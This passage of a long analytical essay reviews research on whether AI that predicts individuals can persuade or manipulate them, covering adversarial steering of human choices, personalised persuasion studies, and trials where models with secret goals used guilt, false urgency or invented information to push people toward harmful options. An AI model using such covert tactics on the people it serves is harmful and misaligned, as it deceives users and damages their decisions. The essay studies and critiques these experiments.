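| Survey answers (exact matches) | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 67% |
| Personality traits (average error on a scale from 1 to 5) | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Choices in economic games (average error on a scale from 0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 | None |

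The survey result is impressive. After normalisation it would be about 92%, compared with about 75% for always guessing the most common answer.

These simulations were much better than earlier ones at capturing what was distinctive about a person. Simulations given only demographic facts matched a generic simulation, given no information about the person, 75% of the time and the real person 61% of the time. Simulations given interviews and surveys matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the real person 73% of the time. The accuracy gap by education was also smaller, at 2.7 percentage points compared with 6.9 for demographic facts alone.

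Most of the improvement since 2024 seems to come from the extra data rather than the newer model. With interviews alone, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 69.4% of the time, barely more than the 68.85% in the original study. The comparison is rough, because the two versions may have scored slightly different sets of questions.

When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each interview transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining text was about 1,300 words, which a regular user might type to a chatbot in a week, though probably not on such a wide range of subjects. Replacing the full transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy only to 68.7%, so the wording of people's answers mattered very little.

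Fine-tuning raised survey accuracy further. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, on responses from the study, and it was right 75.2% of the time, closing 79% of the gap. It beat Claude by only 2.4 points, whereas a fine-tuned model beat the best frontier model by 17 points in the UK AI Security Institute's guessing game. Chiron's 50.4% on withheld answers is lower than either result, but it covers many more subjects and has no comparable baseline, so it isn't clear which system predicts individuals best.

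Of the three tasks, the economic games most resemble the saver's decision, because people played them for real money. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The simulations overestimated how much people would try to maximise their earnings. Giving the model more information about the person didn't reduce its average error, and if anything the simulations based on interviews and surveys tracked individual choices less closely than those based on demographic facts.

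The fine-tuned model had a lower average error in the games, 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer. Giving everyone the same answer can produce a lower error than guessing the average. If four players each give away half their money and a fifth gives nothing, the average gift is 40%. Guessing 40% for everyone is off by 16 percentage points on average, while guessing 50% is off by 10. The lower error is therefore weak evidence that the model could tell generous players from selfish ones.

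Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a chatbot could describe the saver's opinions accurately but still predict poorly what she will do with her $10,000. A record of her past financial decisions might help more than an interview about her life, just as Centaur's predictions improved when it was given people's earlier choices in the same task.

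Large technology companies have records like that for huge numbers of people. Clemens Stachl of the University of St. Gallen, an outside expert quoted in heise online's *Study*, is certain that they already use similar models to predict what people will buy and watch. He says nobody outside the companies knows how accurate these predictions are, because the models are trade secrets.

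## Does being able to predict a person give power to change what they do?

A chatbot that can predict with certainty that the saver will refuse the expensive fund may still be unable to predict which message, if any, would make her accept it. To influence her, it has to predict how her decision depends on what it writes.

The influence of a message on one person is the difference between two responses:

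influence = response with the message − response without it

If buying counts as 1 and refusing as 0, a message has an influence of 1 on a saver who buys only because of it, 0 on a saver who would do the same without it, and −1 on a saver who refuses only because of it. Nobody can observe both what a saver does after reading the message and what she would have done without it. Testing the other option a month later doesn't solve this, because she will remember the first conversation and prices may have changed.

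Suppose the chatbot sends an inflation warning to four savers and correctly predicts all four decisions. The last two columns show two possibilities for what they would have done without the warning:

| Saver | Decision after the warning | Without it, if the warning had no influence | Without it, if the warning caused the purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buys | Buys | Refuses |
| B | Buys | Buys | Refuses |
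| C | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| D | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

If the third column is right, the chatbot predicts perfectly but influences no one, whereas if the fourth is right, its warning caused two sales. Its records are the same in both cases, so its accuracy can't show which column is right. If the warning has no influence and the chatbot sends it only to A and B, everyone it contacts will buy, and its owner could easily credit the warning with sales that would have happened anyway.

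A randomised experiment can measure the average influence across a group, but not the influence on A in particular. An average of zero could mean that the warning affects nobody, or that it wins over as many savers as it puts off. In the second case, a chatbot that could predict which savers the warning would win over would gain by warning only them. Political microtargeting, which tailors messages to people's traits, depends on such differences in response. But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) points to a body of research suggesting that these differences are rare and that a persuasive political message tends to move different groups in similar ways.

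### Steering people with a model of their choices

When someone makes many small decisions in a row, a system can learn how they respond to what it does. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used this to turn prediction into influence. Their experiments came two years before ChatGPT, and their models of people were tiny neural networks with ten units or fewer. The method had three steps:

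1. They recorded people doing a task and trained a network, the "learner model", to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.
2. They trained a second system, the "adversary", against the learner model. The adversary controlled part of the task and improved by trial and error, earning points whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. Training it on real people would have taken far too many rounds.
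3. They tried the adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the learner model kept track of each person's choices and the adversary used this to decide what to do next. This is called a closed loop, because each choice affects the adversary's next move.

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and won a cent whenever their choice had a reward behind it. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, but it controlled the timing. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target. After the researchers trained the learner model on data from 484 people, 157 new people chose the target 70% of the time. With equal rewards and no steering, that figure should be about 50%.

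Dezfouli and colleagues examined simulations to see how the adversary did this. It tended to place rewards behind the target when the person was likely to choose it, and behind the other square when the person was likely to miss them. Some simulated people usually went back to the target after finding nothing behind the other square, so the adversary used up one of the other square's rewards just after such an attempt. Prediction gave the adversary power directly in this task, because it could hide a reward behind any square it predicted the person would not choose.

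The adversary's success depended on training it against a model of the right kind of chooser. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple formula for learning from rewards, and tested it on the learner model trained on human choices. It got that model to choose the target 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary designed for humans.

In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary received no information about how each person was doing, so it influenced them using only a prediction about people in general. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes.

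The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 monetary units and chose how much to invest with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to repay. One adversary, designed to earn as much as possible, repaid generously early on, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid random amounts. Another adversary, designed to equalize the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap between them, so the same method can also make an outcome fairer.

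The trust game data came from people playing with the random partner. Because the repayments didn't depend on anything the person had done, the learner model could learn how repayments changed later investments. Ordinary sales records are less useful for this. If the saver's chatbot has always sent warnings to anxious people, a model trained on its records can't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the anxiety.

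These adversaries also controlled what people won, which the saver's chatbot can't do. A closer comparison would be a shopping app that decides when to offer each customer a discount. The researchers also didn't test how much the closed loop contributed, which they could have done by giving some people the reward sequence the adversary had chosen for somebody else.

### Steering people without a detailed model

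Later work on the two-squares task tested whether influencing people requires a quantitative model. *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, the 2019 paper that announced a competition to steer people in this task, first simulated a person who followed Q-learning. The simulated person chose the target 64% of the time under a reward schedule designed with the Q-learning formula, compared with 55% under a schedule based on intuition and 53% under one designed with the wrong model.

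The competition then tested schedules on more than 3,000 people, and the published accounts of who won seem to conflict. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most effective schedule used CATIE, a mathematical model that combines several habits, such as following trends and repeating earlier choices. The research paper it describes, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), also concludes that schedules designed with models worked best. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their own entry, which they designed around a psychological idea, beat all the others.

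The most likely explanation is that the first two accounts cover only schedules fixed in advance. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues won a separate track of the competition, for schedules that could react to each person's choices. Their schedule beat the best fixed one by about five percentage points, and some of that lead may have come from being able to react. But it also beat the other entries that could react, so the idea behind it probably helped.

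Their idea was that people like patterns. The algorithm rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, and so on. If someone tried the other square, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the figure Dezfouli and colleagues got with a trained adversary. The two experiments used different participants, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a general rule of thumb about people can steer someone as well as a learned model that tracks their choices. Similarly, a chatbot trained on user feedback might learn which replies work without building an explicit model of anyone.

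The steering also cost people money. Those who faced the pattern algorithm won about 25 of the 50 rewards, roughly what they would have got by choosing at random. Among them, the people who divided their choices most evenly won 28 on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

A better model of people can still help an AI change what they do when other things are equal. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant worked normally with teams of people for ten rounds, then tried to damage their decisions for fifteen. It planned its attacks using a machine-learned model of how people behave for 13 teams and a model from cognitive science for another 12. Both groups scored below the projection from their first ten rounds, but the drop was statistically significant only with the machine-learned model, which also did significantly more damage than the other. The projection can't replace a control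 group because teams might have got worse anyway as they tired, but tiredness wouldn't explain the difference between the two groups.

### Giving a chatbot facts about the person

Chatbots mostly influence people through words, and most experiments on personalised persuasion give the model a few facts about the reader. Results from 2024 were mixed. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages matched to people's psychology and measured readers' attitudes and intentions. Of 33 tests, 30 favoured the matched messages and 20 were statistically significant. If matching had no effect, only one or two significant results would be expected by chance.

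Hackenburg and Margetts used GPT-4 to write messages of about 200 words, each on one of four political issues. Some people received one message tailored to as many as nine of their attributes, such as age, education and party, while others received one untargeted message. Compared with a control group, the tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the untargeted ones by 6.20. The difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that tailoring helped. Using nine attributes was no better than using one. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) agrees that this doesn't prove personalisation is ineffective, since an advantage might appear with a stronger model or a different design.

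Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, did find one. They assigned 900 people to debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. In half the debates, the opponent saw six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate, from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the odds of ending up in greater agreement with the opponent:

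| Opponent | Odds compared with a human who had no facts |
|---|---|
| Human with the facts | 15.7% lower (not significant) |
| GPT-4 without the facts | 21.9% higher (not significant) |
| GPT-4 with the facts | 81.2% higher |

The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. This figure is calculated from the last row as 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. It compares GPT-4 with the facts to humans without them, so it combines the effect of the facts with the difference between GPT-4 and humans. Comparisons between AI and humans, including the UK AI Security Institute's contest with expert persuaders, do not measure whether personal information helps.

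We can estimate how much the facts helped by dividing GPT-4's odds with them by its odds without them. This gives 1.812 ÷ 1.219, or about 1.49, which corresponds to GPT-4 being more persuasive with the facts than without them about 60% of the time, again leaving out ties. That is still a sizeable advantage, but the evidence for it is weaker. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time if the facts had no effect.

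*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) concluded that a model's post-training and instructions were likely to affect its persuasiveness more than personalisation. The study tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned to write, made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These are relative increases, so a conversation that moved opinion by 10 points would move it by about 15 after a 51% increase.

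Where post-training and prompting made the models more persuasive, they did so by getting the models to use more information, and they also made them less accurate. This reliance on information helps explain why knowing the person matters less in politics than one might expect, and it fits with o3's ability to persuade people while asking them very little.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in how much the model knew about each person. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), researchers in most studies tell a model to tailor its answers to a person's opinions or demographics, while products such as ChatGPT and Claude can store memories of their users. Park and colleagues' simulations also predicted individuals poorly from demographic facts, and much better from interviews and survey answers. We can therefore infer little from the small effects of limited profiles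 about a chatbot that has talked to the saver every day for a year. But more information may not help if it doesn't reveal which messages work on her.

The way a model uses the information matters too. GPT-4 wrote one fixed message in Hackenburg and Margetts' study, but it could respond to its opponent in Salvi and colleagues' debates. A model may also rely on stereotypes. If it learns that the saver is 62 and religious, it might write about grandchildren and charity when she only wants to know the fee. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that reducing a varied group to one typical opinion could make tailored messages stereotypical or off-putting.

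Some studies measure how persuasive people think a message is, which may not match how much it influences them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, from 2024, found that people rated real political adverts as more persuasive when the adverts suited their level of openness to experience. But a person can think an argument is good without changing their mind. For example, one participant in a 2026 experiment called the chatbot's points "quite valid" but reported already having a very strong opinion.

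In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model received measurements of the participant's heart rate and pupil size after each turn. Participants didn't learn about this until halfway through the study.

Opinions moved towards the chatbot in 25 of the 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of the 46 without it. The researchers left out three conversations in which the participant started neutral. On average, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% range from 0.06 to 1.07. Before participants knew about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive when sensing was on.

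The chatbot may have been more persuasive with sensing on because of its instructions, rather than because it exploited measurements of people's bodies. In those conversations, the model also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt, which could have changed how it argued even if the measurements were useless. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark with sensing on, compared with 92% with it off, so it may have been more persuasive simply because it asked fewer questions and made more assertions.

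In an earlier test of the chatbot's replies, Wei and colleagues varied the data and the instructions separately. Judges saw signs that a reply adapted to emotion in 99.6% of cases when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the data. This shows that the combination changed the replies, but not that the model had inferred the right emotion or that a correct inference is what changed people's minds. The main experiment only compared a model that had both the data and the instructions with one that had neither.

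Salvi and colleagues' experiment has a milder version of this problem. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the six facts, they also told it to use them "astutely" to make more persuasive arguments. That instruction might have improved its arguments even if the facts had described someone else.

### The shuffled-profile control

Researchers can separate these explanations with a shuffled-profile control, in which the system receives somebody else's profile and is told it belongs to the person it is addressing. Everything else stays the same, including the instruction to tailor the message and the length of the profile. The value of having the right profile is then:

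gain from the right profile = influence with own profile − influence with somebody else's profile

Giving Wei and colleagues' chatbot heart-rate readings from another participant would test whether its advantage depends on matching the readings to the person. If the chatbot became less persuasive, the matching must have contributed. If it were just as persuasive, its advantage would have come from the instructions or from having any readings at all. The same test would work for Salvi and colleagues' six facts.

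Hackenburg and Margetts included something close to this control, in which GPT-4 tailored messages to incorrect attributes. Those messages moved opinion by 3.12 points, compared with 4.83 for correctly tailored messages and 6.20 for untailored ones. Taken at face value, tailoring to the wrong attributes lost 3.08 points relative to not tailoring, and using the right attributes recovered 1.71 points, about half of that loss. The loss was statistically significant but the 1.71-point gain was not, except on support for NATO, where correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 5.62 points and wrongly tailored ones by 0.96.

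*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) made a similar comparison with real money. People read six short appeals from cancer charities, half written by GPT-4.5 and half by humans, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were tailored to a very different person. In the mismatched condition, for example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would get an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

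In the first study, with 658 people, personalised appeals raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly personalised appeals raised less. In the second, with 642 people, the average personalised appeal raised 13.7% of the 10-cent bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic appeal and 11.0% for a wrongly personalised one. The gain over a generic appeal was about a quarter of a cent. Because the appeals drew on the same bonus, some of that gain may have come from the other charities rather than from the reader's own share.

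It isn't clear that the model caused the gain. The second study reused GPT-4.5's appeals from the first but had new human writers, who wrote personalised appeals for people like themselves. Readers rated GPT-4.5's appeals no more persuasive when they were correctly personalised (4.93 out of 7) than when they were generic (4.94), but clearly less persuasive when they were personalised to the wrong profile (4.55).

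The choice of wrong profile matters as well. Suppose 80% of savers are anxious and 20% are confident, a message for the right type sells to 40%, and a message for the wrong type sells to 30%. A randomly chosen profile will have the right type 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The results would be:

| What the chatbot uses | Savers who buy |
|---|---|
| The saver's own profile | 40% |
| No profile (it treats everyone as anxious) | 38% |
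| A random saver's profile | 36.8% |
| The opposite profile | 30% |

Matching a message to the saver's profile appears to add 10 points compared with using the opposite profile and 3.2 points compared with using a random one. But a chatbot without profiles would do better than either alternative by writing to everyone as if they were anxious. Compared with that approach, personalisation adds only 2 points.

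A study therefore needs to compare a chatbot given the right profile with one given a shuffled profile, and with a strong general message written without a profile. Knowing the person gives the chatbot extra power only if it beats both. If it beats only the general message, something other than knowledge of the person is making it more persuasive. If it beats only the shuffled profile, as in Caffier and colleagues' first study, the profiles aren't needed, because the general message works at least as well.

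Shuffling profiles is harder in a long conversation because the saver can correct the chatbot. If it treats her as a confident investor and she replies that she has never bought a fund, it will probably stop relying on the false profile. The difference in effect between the right profile and the shuffled one would then shrink, even if the chatbot was making good use of what it learned about her during the conversation. To measure the effect of that learning, researchers could have the chatbot choose each message from a fixed set, then give some savers the messages it chose in someone else's conversation.

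## What do experiments on people show about manipulation by AI?

Most experiments on manipulation give the model a goal but no profile of each person, let it talk to people, and measure how much their views or choices change compared with a control group. How to interpret the result depends on what the control group did. If some savers talk to a chatbot that pushes an expensive fund while others read a leaflet, a difference in what they buy could come from the chatbot's tactics or just from talking to a chatbot.

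### Policy, money and health

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person made one of three kinds of decision: whether to support a public policy, how to split a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one, or which of two health supplements to prefer. They gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

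- The control group saw no AI. They turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one side.
- The hidden-goal group chatted with a model that was secretly trying to move them to one side. Its instructions told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
- The manipulation group chatted with a model that also had a secret goal, but its instructions told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency.

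Afterwards people gave their view again. "Switched" in the table below means that someone who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint. "Strengthened" means that someone who started neutral or on the favoured side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, but their counts convert to these percentages:

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Told to manipulate |
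|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Odds ratios can make these differences sound larger than they are. The largest in the study, 4.76 for strengthened views in finance, corresponds to 49% compared with 17%.

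In finance, both groups that used the model did much better than the cards, but this comparison can't show that manipulation was responsible, because only those two groups had a conversation. A chatbot that made an honest case for one of the funds would probably have beaten the cards too. In a study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the figure for GPT-4.5 was 52%.

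Comparing the last two columns is a better test of manipulation, because both groups talked to a model with a secret goal. In policy, the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference. In finance, it significantly increased the share of people whose views strengthened, but not the share who switched.

The gap was largest for health, where 55% of the manipulation group switched, compared with 41% of the hidden-goal group. But people in the manipulation group also rated the model as more knowledgeable (3.32 out of 5, compared with 2.78) and more helpful (3.16, compared with 2.71). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to its script and be less engaging. If the instruction to manipulate made it less rigid, it may have persuaded more people just by being more engaging. The study can't settle this, because the researchers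 counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations.

In those policy conversations, instructing the model to manipulate people more than tripled the share of its replies that used manipulative tactics. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting, in which case their resistance would explain both why it used guilt and why they were less likely to change their minds.

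The counts are also uncertain because another language model made them. That model was 95% accurate on clear examples of the tactics but only 57% accurate on a set of harder cases that people had labelled.

Akbulut and colleagues also measured behaviour that people believed would cost them money. In the finance task, participants got a bonus of about $1, which they could keep or stake on the investment strategy they had just chosen. In the control group 52% staked some of it, compared with 60% in the hidden-goal group and 62% in the manipulation group. Because participants could stake the bonus only on their own final strategy, this result may partly reflect how confident the conversation made them feel, rather than which fund it moved them to. The models had no significant effect on donations in the policy task or on spending on supplements in the health task.

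The study doesn't show that anyone ended up worse off. The model argued for the stable fund with some people and the risky fund with others, and a sensible person could choose either. The researchers explain that causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical.

### Bad options and hidden motives

The trial in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* comes closer to testing exploitation, because each scenario had one good option and three that were bad for the person choosing. Each of the 233 participants faced three hypothetical scenarios, either all financial or all emotional. The harmful options included an excessive product in the financial scenarios and blaming yourself for a conflict in the emotional ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent, then rated them again.

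Besides the neutral agent, which tried to benefit the user, and the one with a hidden motive to promote a harmful option, the trial had a third agent with a hidden motive plus a set of manipulation strategies from psychology research. The table shows how often people's preferences shifted:

| Shift after the conversation | Neutral agent | Hidden motive | Hidden motive and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
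| Financial: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful financial shifts, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the agent that had a hidden motive. By those figures, the gap between the two agents is about 27 points instead of 33, which is still very large.

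Some of that 33-point gap may come from the neutral agent's good advice rather than the other agent's bad advice. The trial had no group without an agent, so we don't know how much. If, for example, 45% of people would have moved to a harmful option after thinking it over alone, then the neutral agent lowered that share by 17 points and the agent with the hidden motive raised it by 16. How much a chatbot on commission harms the saver depends on whether they would otherwise have had an honest adviser or no adviser.

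Adding the manipulation strategies made no measurable difference to people's decisions, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Each of the six groups had only about 39 people, who made fewer than 120 decisions between them. Even if all those decisions were independent, the 95% range for the effect of the strategies on harmful financial shifts would run from about −15 to +11 points.

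The strategies may also have added little because a model with a hidden motive already comes up with similar tactics. In the DeepMind study, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics in some replies without being told to. Or the strategies may have both helped and hurt. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who met the agent with strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who met the agent with only the hidden motive and none of those who met the neutral agent. Most people in each group still called their agent helpful.

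The agent with strategies most often tried to induce pleasure, doing so in 45.8% of its replies in emotional scenarios and 29.8% in financial ones. It used guilt in about 5% and 2% of replies, respectively, and made-up information in about 2% and 4%. These differences show that it adapted to the type of decision, but they don't show whether it adapted to the individual.

### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

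The UK AI Security Institute has compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on a UK political issue from 0 to 100. They then spent about 14 minutes in a text chat with an AI or a human who argued for that position, without being told whether they were talking to an AI or a human. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. This is a better control than DeepMind's cards because both the control group and the people being persuaded had a conversation.

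The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, averaged eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The effects, relative to the control group, were:

| Who argued for the position | Change in agreement (points) |
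|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 12.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters received eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made 54% more checkable claims afterwards, but their small gain in persuasiveness could be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual humans was higher than the AI average.

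The AI's replies averaged 294 words and started almost immediately, whereas the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the AI had to write replies as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Because the researchers limited speed and length together, we can't tell which mattered more.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from fitting more information into each conversation. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. People also rated the limited AI lower, mostly on how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned. Their ratings of how understood they felt fell about half as much.

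This is good evidence that information, or at least the appearance of it, drove the effect. But the researchers had told the AI to persuade people by providing information, which they had found to be the most effective approach in earlier work. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would rely on facts if left to choose its own methods.

Persuading someone with many claims can also be manipulation if the claims are false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that people were very bad at noticing when their partner had made something up. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at just 0.05 with people's sense that it had lied. If the chatbot gives the saver 37 claims about an investment fund in 14 minutes, she can't check them all. She may also take the number of arguments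 as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them.

There is little sign that the AI's lead depended on particular people being vulnerable. The researchers divided people by demographics, politics and psychology into 49 overlapping groups, and the AI significantly outperformed humans in 45 of them. Its lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). Someone could exploit a lack of knowledge, but honest information should also help most when people know little.

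The fourth experiment compared an AI, Claude Opus 4.6, with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, but people rated it higher than the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, including whether it stirred their emotions and drew them into commitments. This experiment didn't include a slowed-down AI, so we don't know whether the AI's advantage again came from how much it wrote.

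The effects had faded substantially when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The fading matters less for the saver, because a salesperson needs her to stay persuaded only until she buys the fund.

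### Real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could change what people think and whether it could get them to act, with 14,779 people in the UK. Each person was assigned a real petition on a topic such as animal welfare or child poverty, then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI was instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim, except in the control group, where it chatted about a neutral subject. To count as having signed, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

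The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. The second experiment also compared eight strategies:

| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any combination the AI chose | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for gradually larger commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

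The four strategies not shown, which included emotional appeals and making people imagine regretting inaction, fell between the last two rows. Facts about the issue were the most effective strategy for changing people's opinions but the least effective for getting them to sign. How much people said they had learned also correlated strongly with changes in opinion but not with signing.

This complicates the explanation that AI persuades people mainly by giving them information. But the strategy based on facts had about two thirds of the effect of the best one, so most of the effect didn't require emotional appeals or escalating commitments. Some of the effect may have come from people spending seven minutes on a petition they would otherwise have ignored.

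Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how much it increased petition signing. But they had few versions to compare. The first experiment had 15, so its correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. Their more convincing evidence is that the effect on opinions was concentrated among people who didn't already support the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who did.

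The AI was therefore mostly getting people to act on views they already held. That usually isn't against their interests, but the same skill could be harmful in a sales conversation. The saver already wants to invest, so a chatbot that can overcome her hesitation could get her to buy the expensive fund.

### Experts and an honest agent

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public, who might know little about the subject. *Who's Aligned to Whom*, an Anthropic study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin from October 2026, instead tested 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. They used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse whether an advisory programme had helped a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

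The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent favoured. Participants didn't know this. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for its side. It also had instructions to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other answer, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

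The analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. A coin flip determined which answer the agent preferred, so the agent being right can't explain why the analysts agreed with it so often.

The analysts might have gone along with the agent because both answers were acceptable and arguing would have taken effort. But even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. Indifference alone can't easily explain that difference, although someone can hold an opinion without caring much about it.

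The agent's influence on the final recommendation is less certain. A coin flip also decided which recommendation the agent favoured, and this shifted the analysts' recommendations by 17 points, which could be due to chance. However, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis, which the researchers describe as exploratory, suggests that the agent could affect the conclusion by influencing how analysts reached it, without arguing for the conclusion itself. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

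When the analysts had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Asking people whether an AI influenced them is therefore a poor way to measure its influence. If a regulator surveyed savers who had bought the expensive fund, many might sincerely say that buying it was their own idea.

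Following the agent may still have been reasonable. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 55% of analyses done without the AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The coin flips didn't determine who used the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But if the agent is usually more careful than the analysts, it makes sense for them to trust it on close decisions, and a dishonest agent could abuse that trust.

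### Exploitation or information?

None of these experiments shows everything that exploitation requires, which is a harmful choice that the AI caused by using a person's weakness:

| Experiment | Was the choice bad for people? | What explains the AI's effect? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's three kinds of decision | Not shown | Conversation, information or manipulation |
| Hidden motives (233 people) | Yes, but hypothetical | Bad advice, possibly including the use of weaknesses |
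| Opinions on UK politics | Not shown | Mostly the amount of information, true or false |
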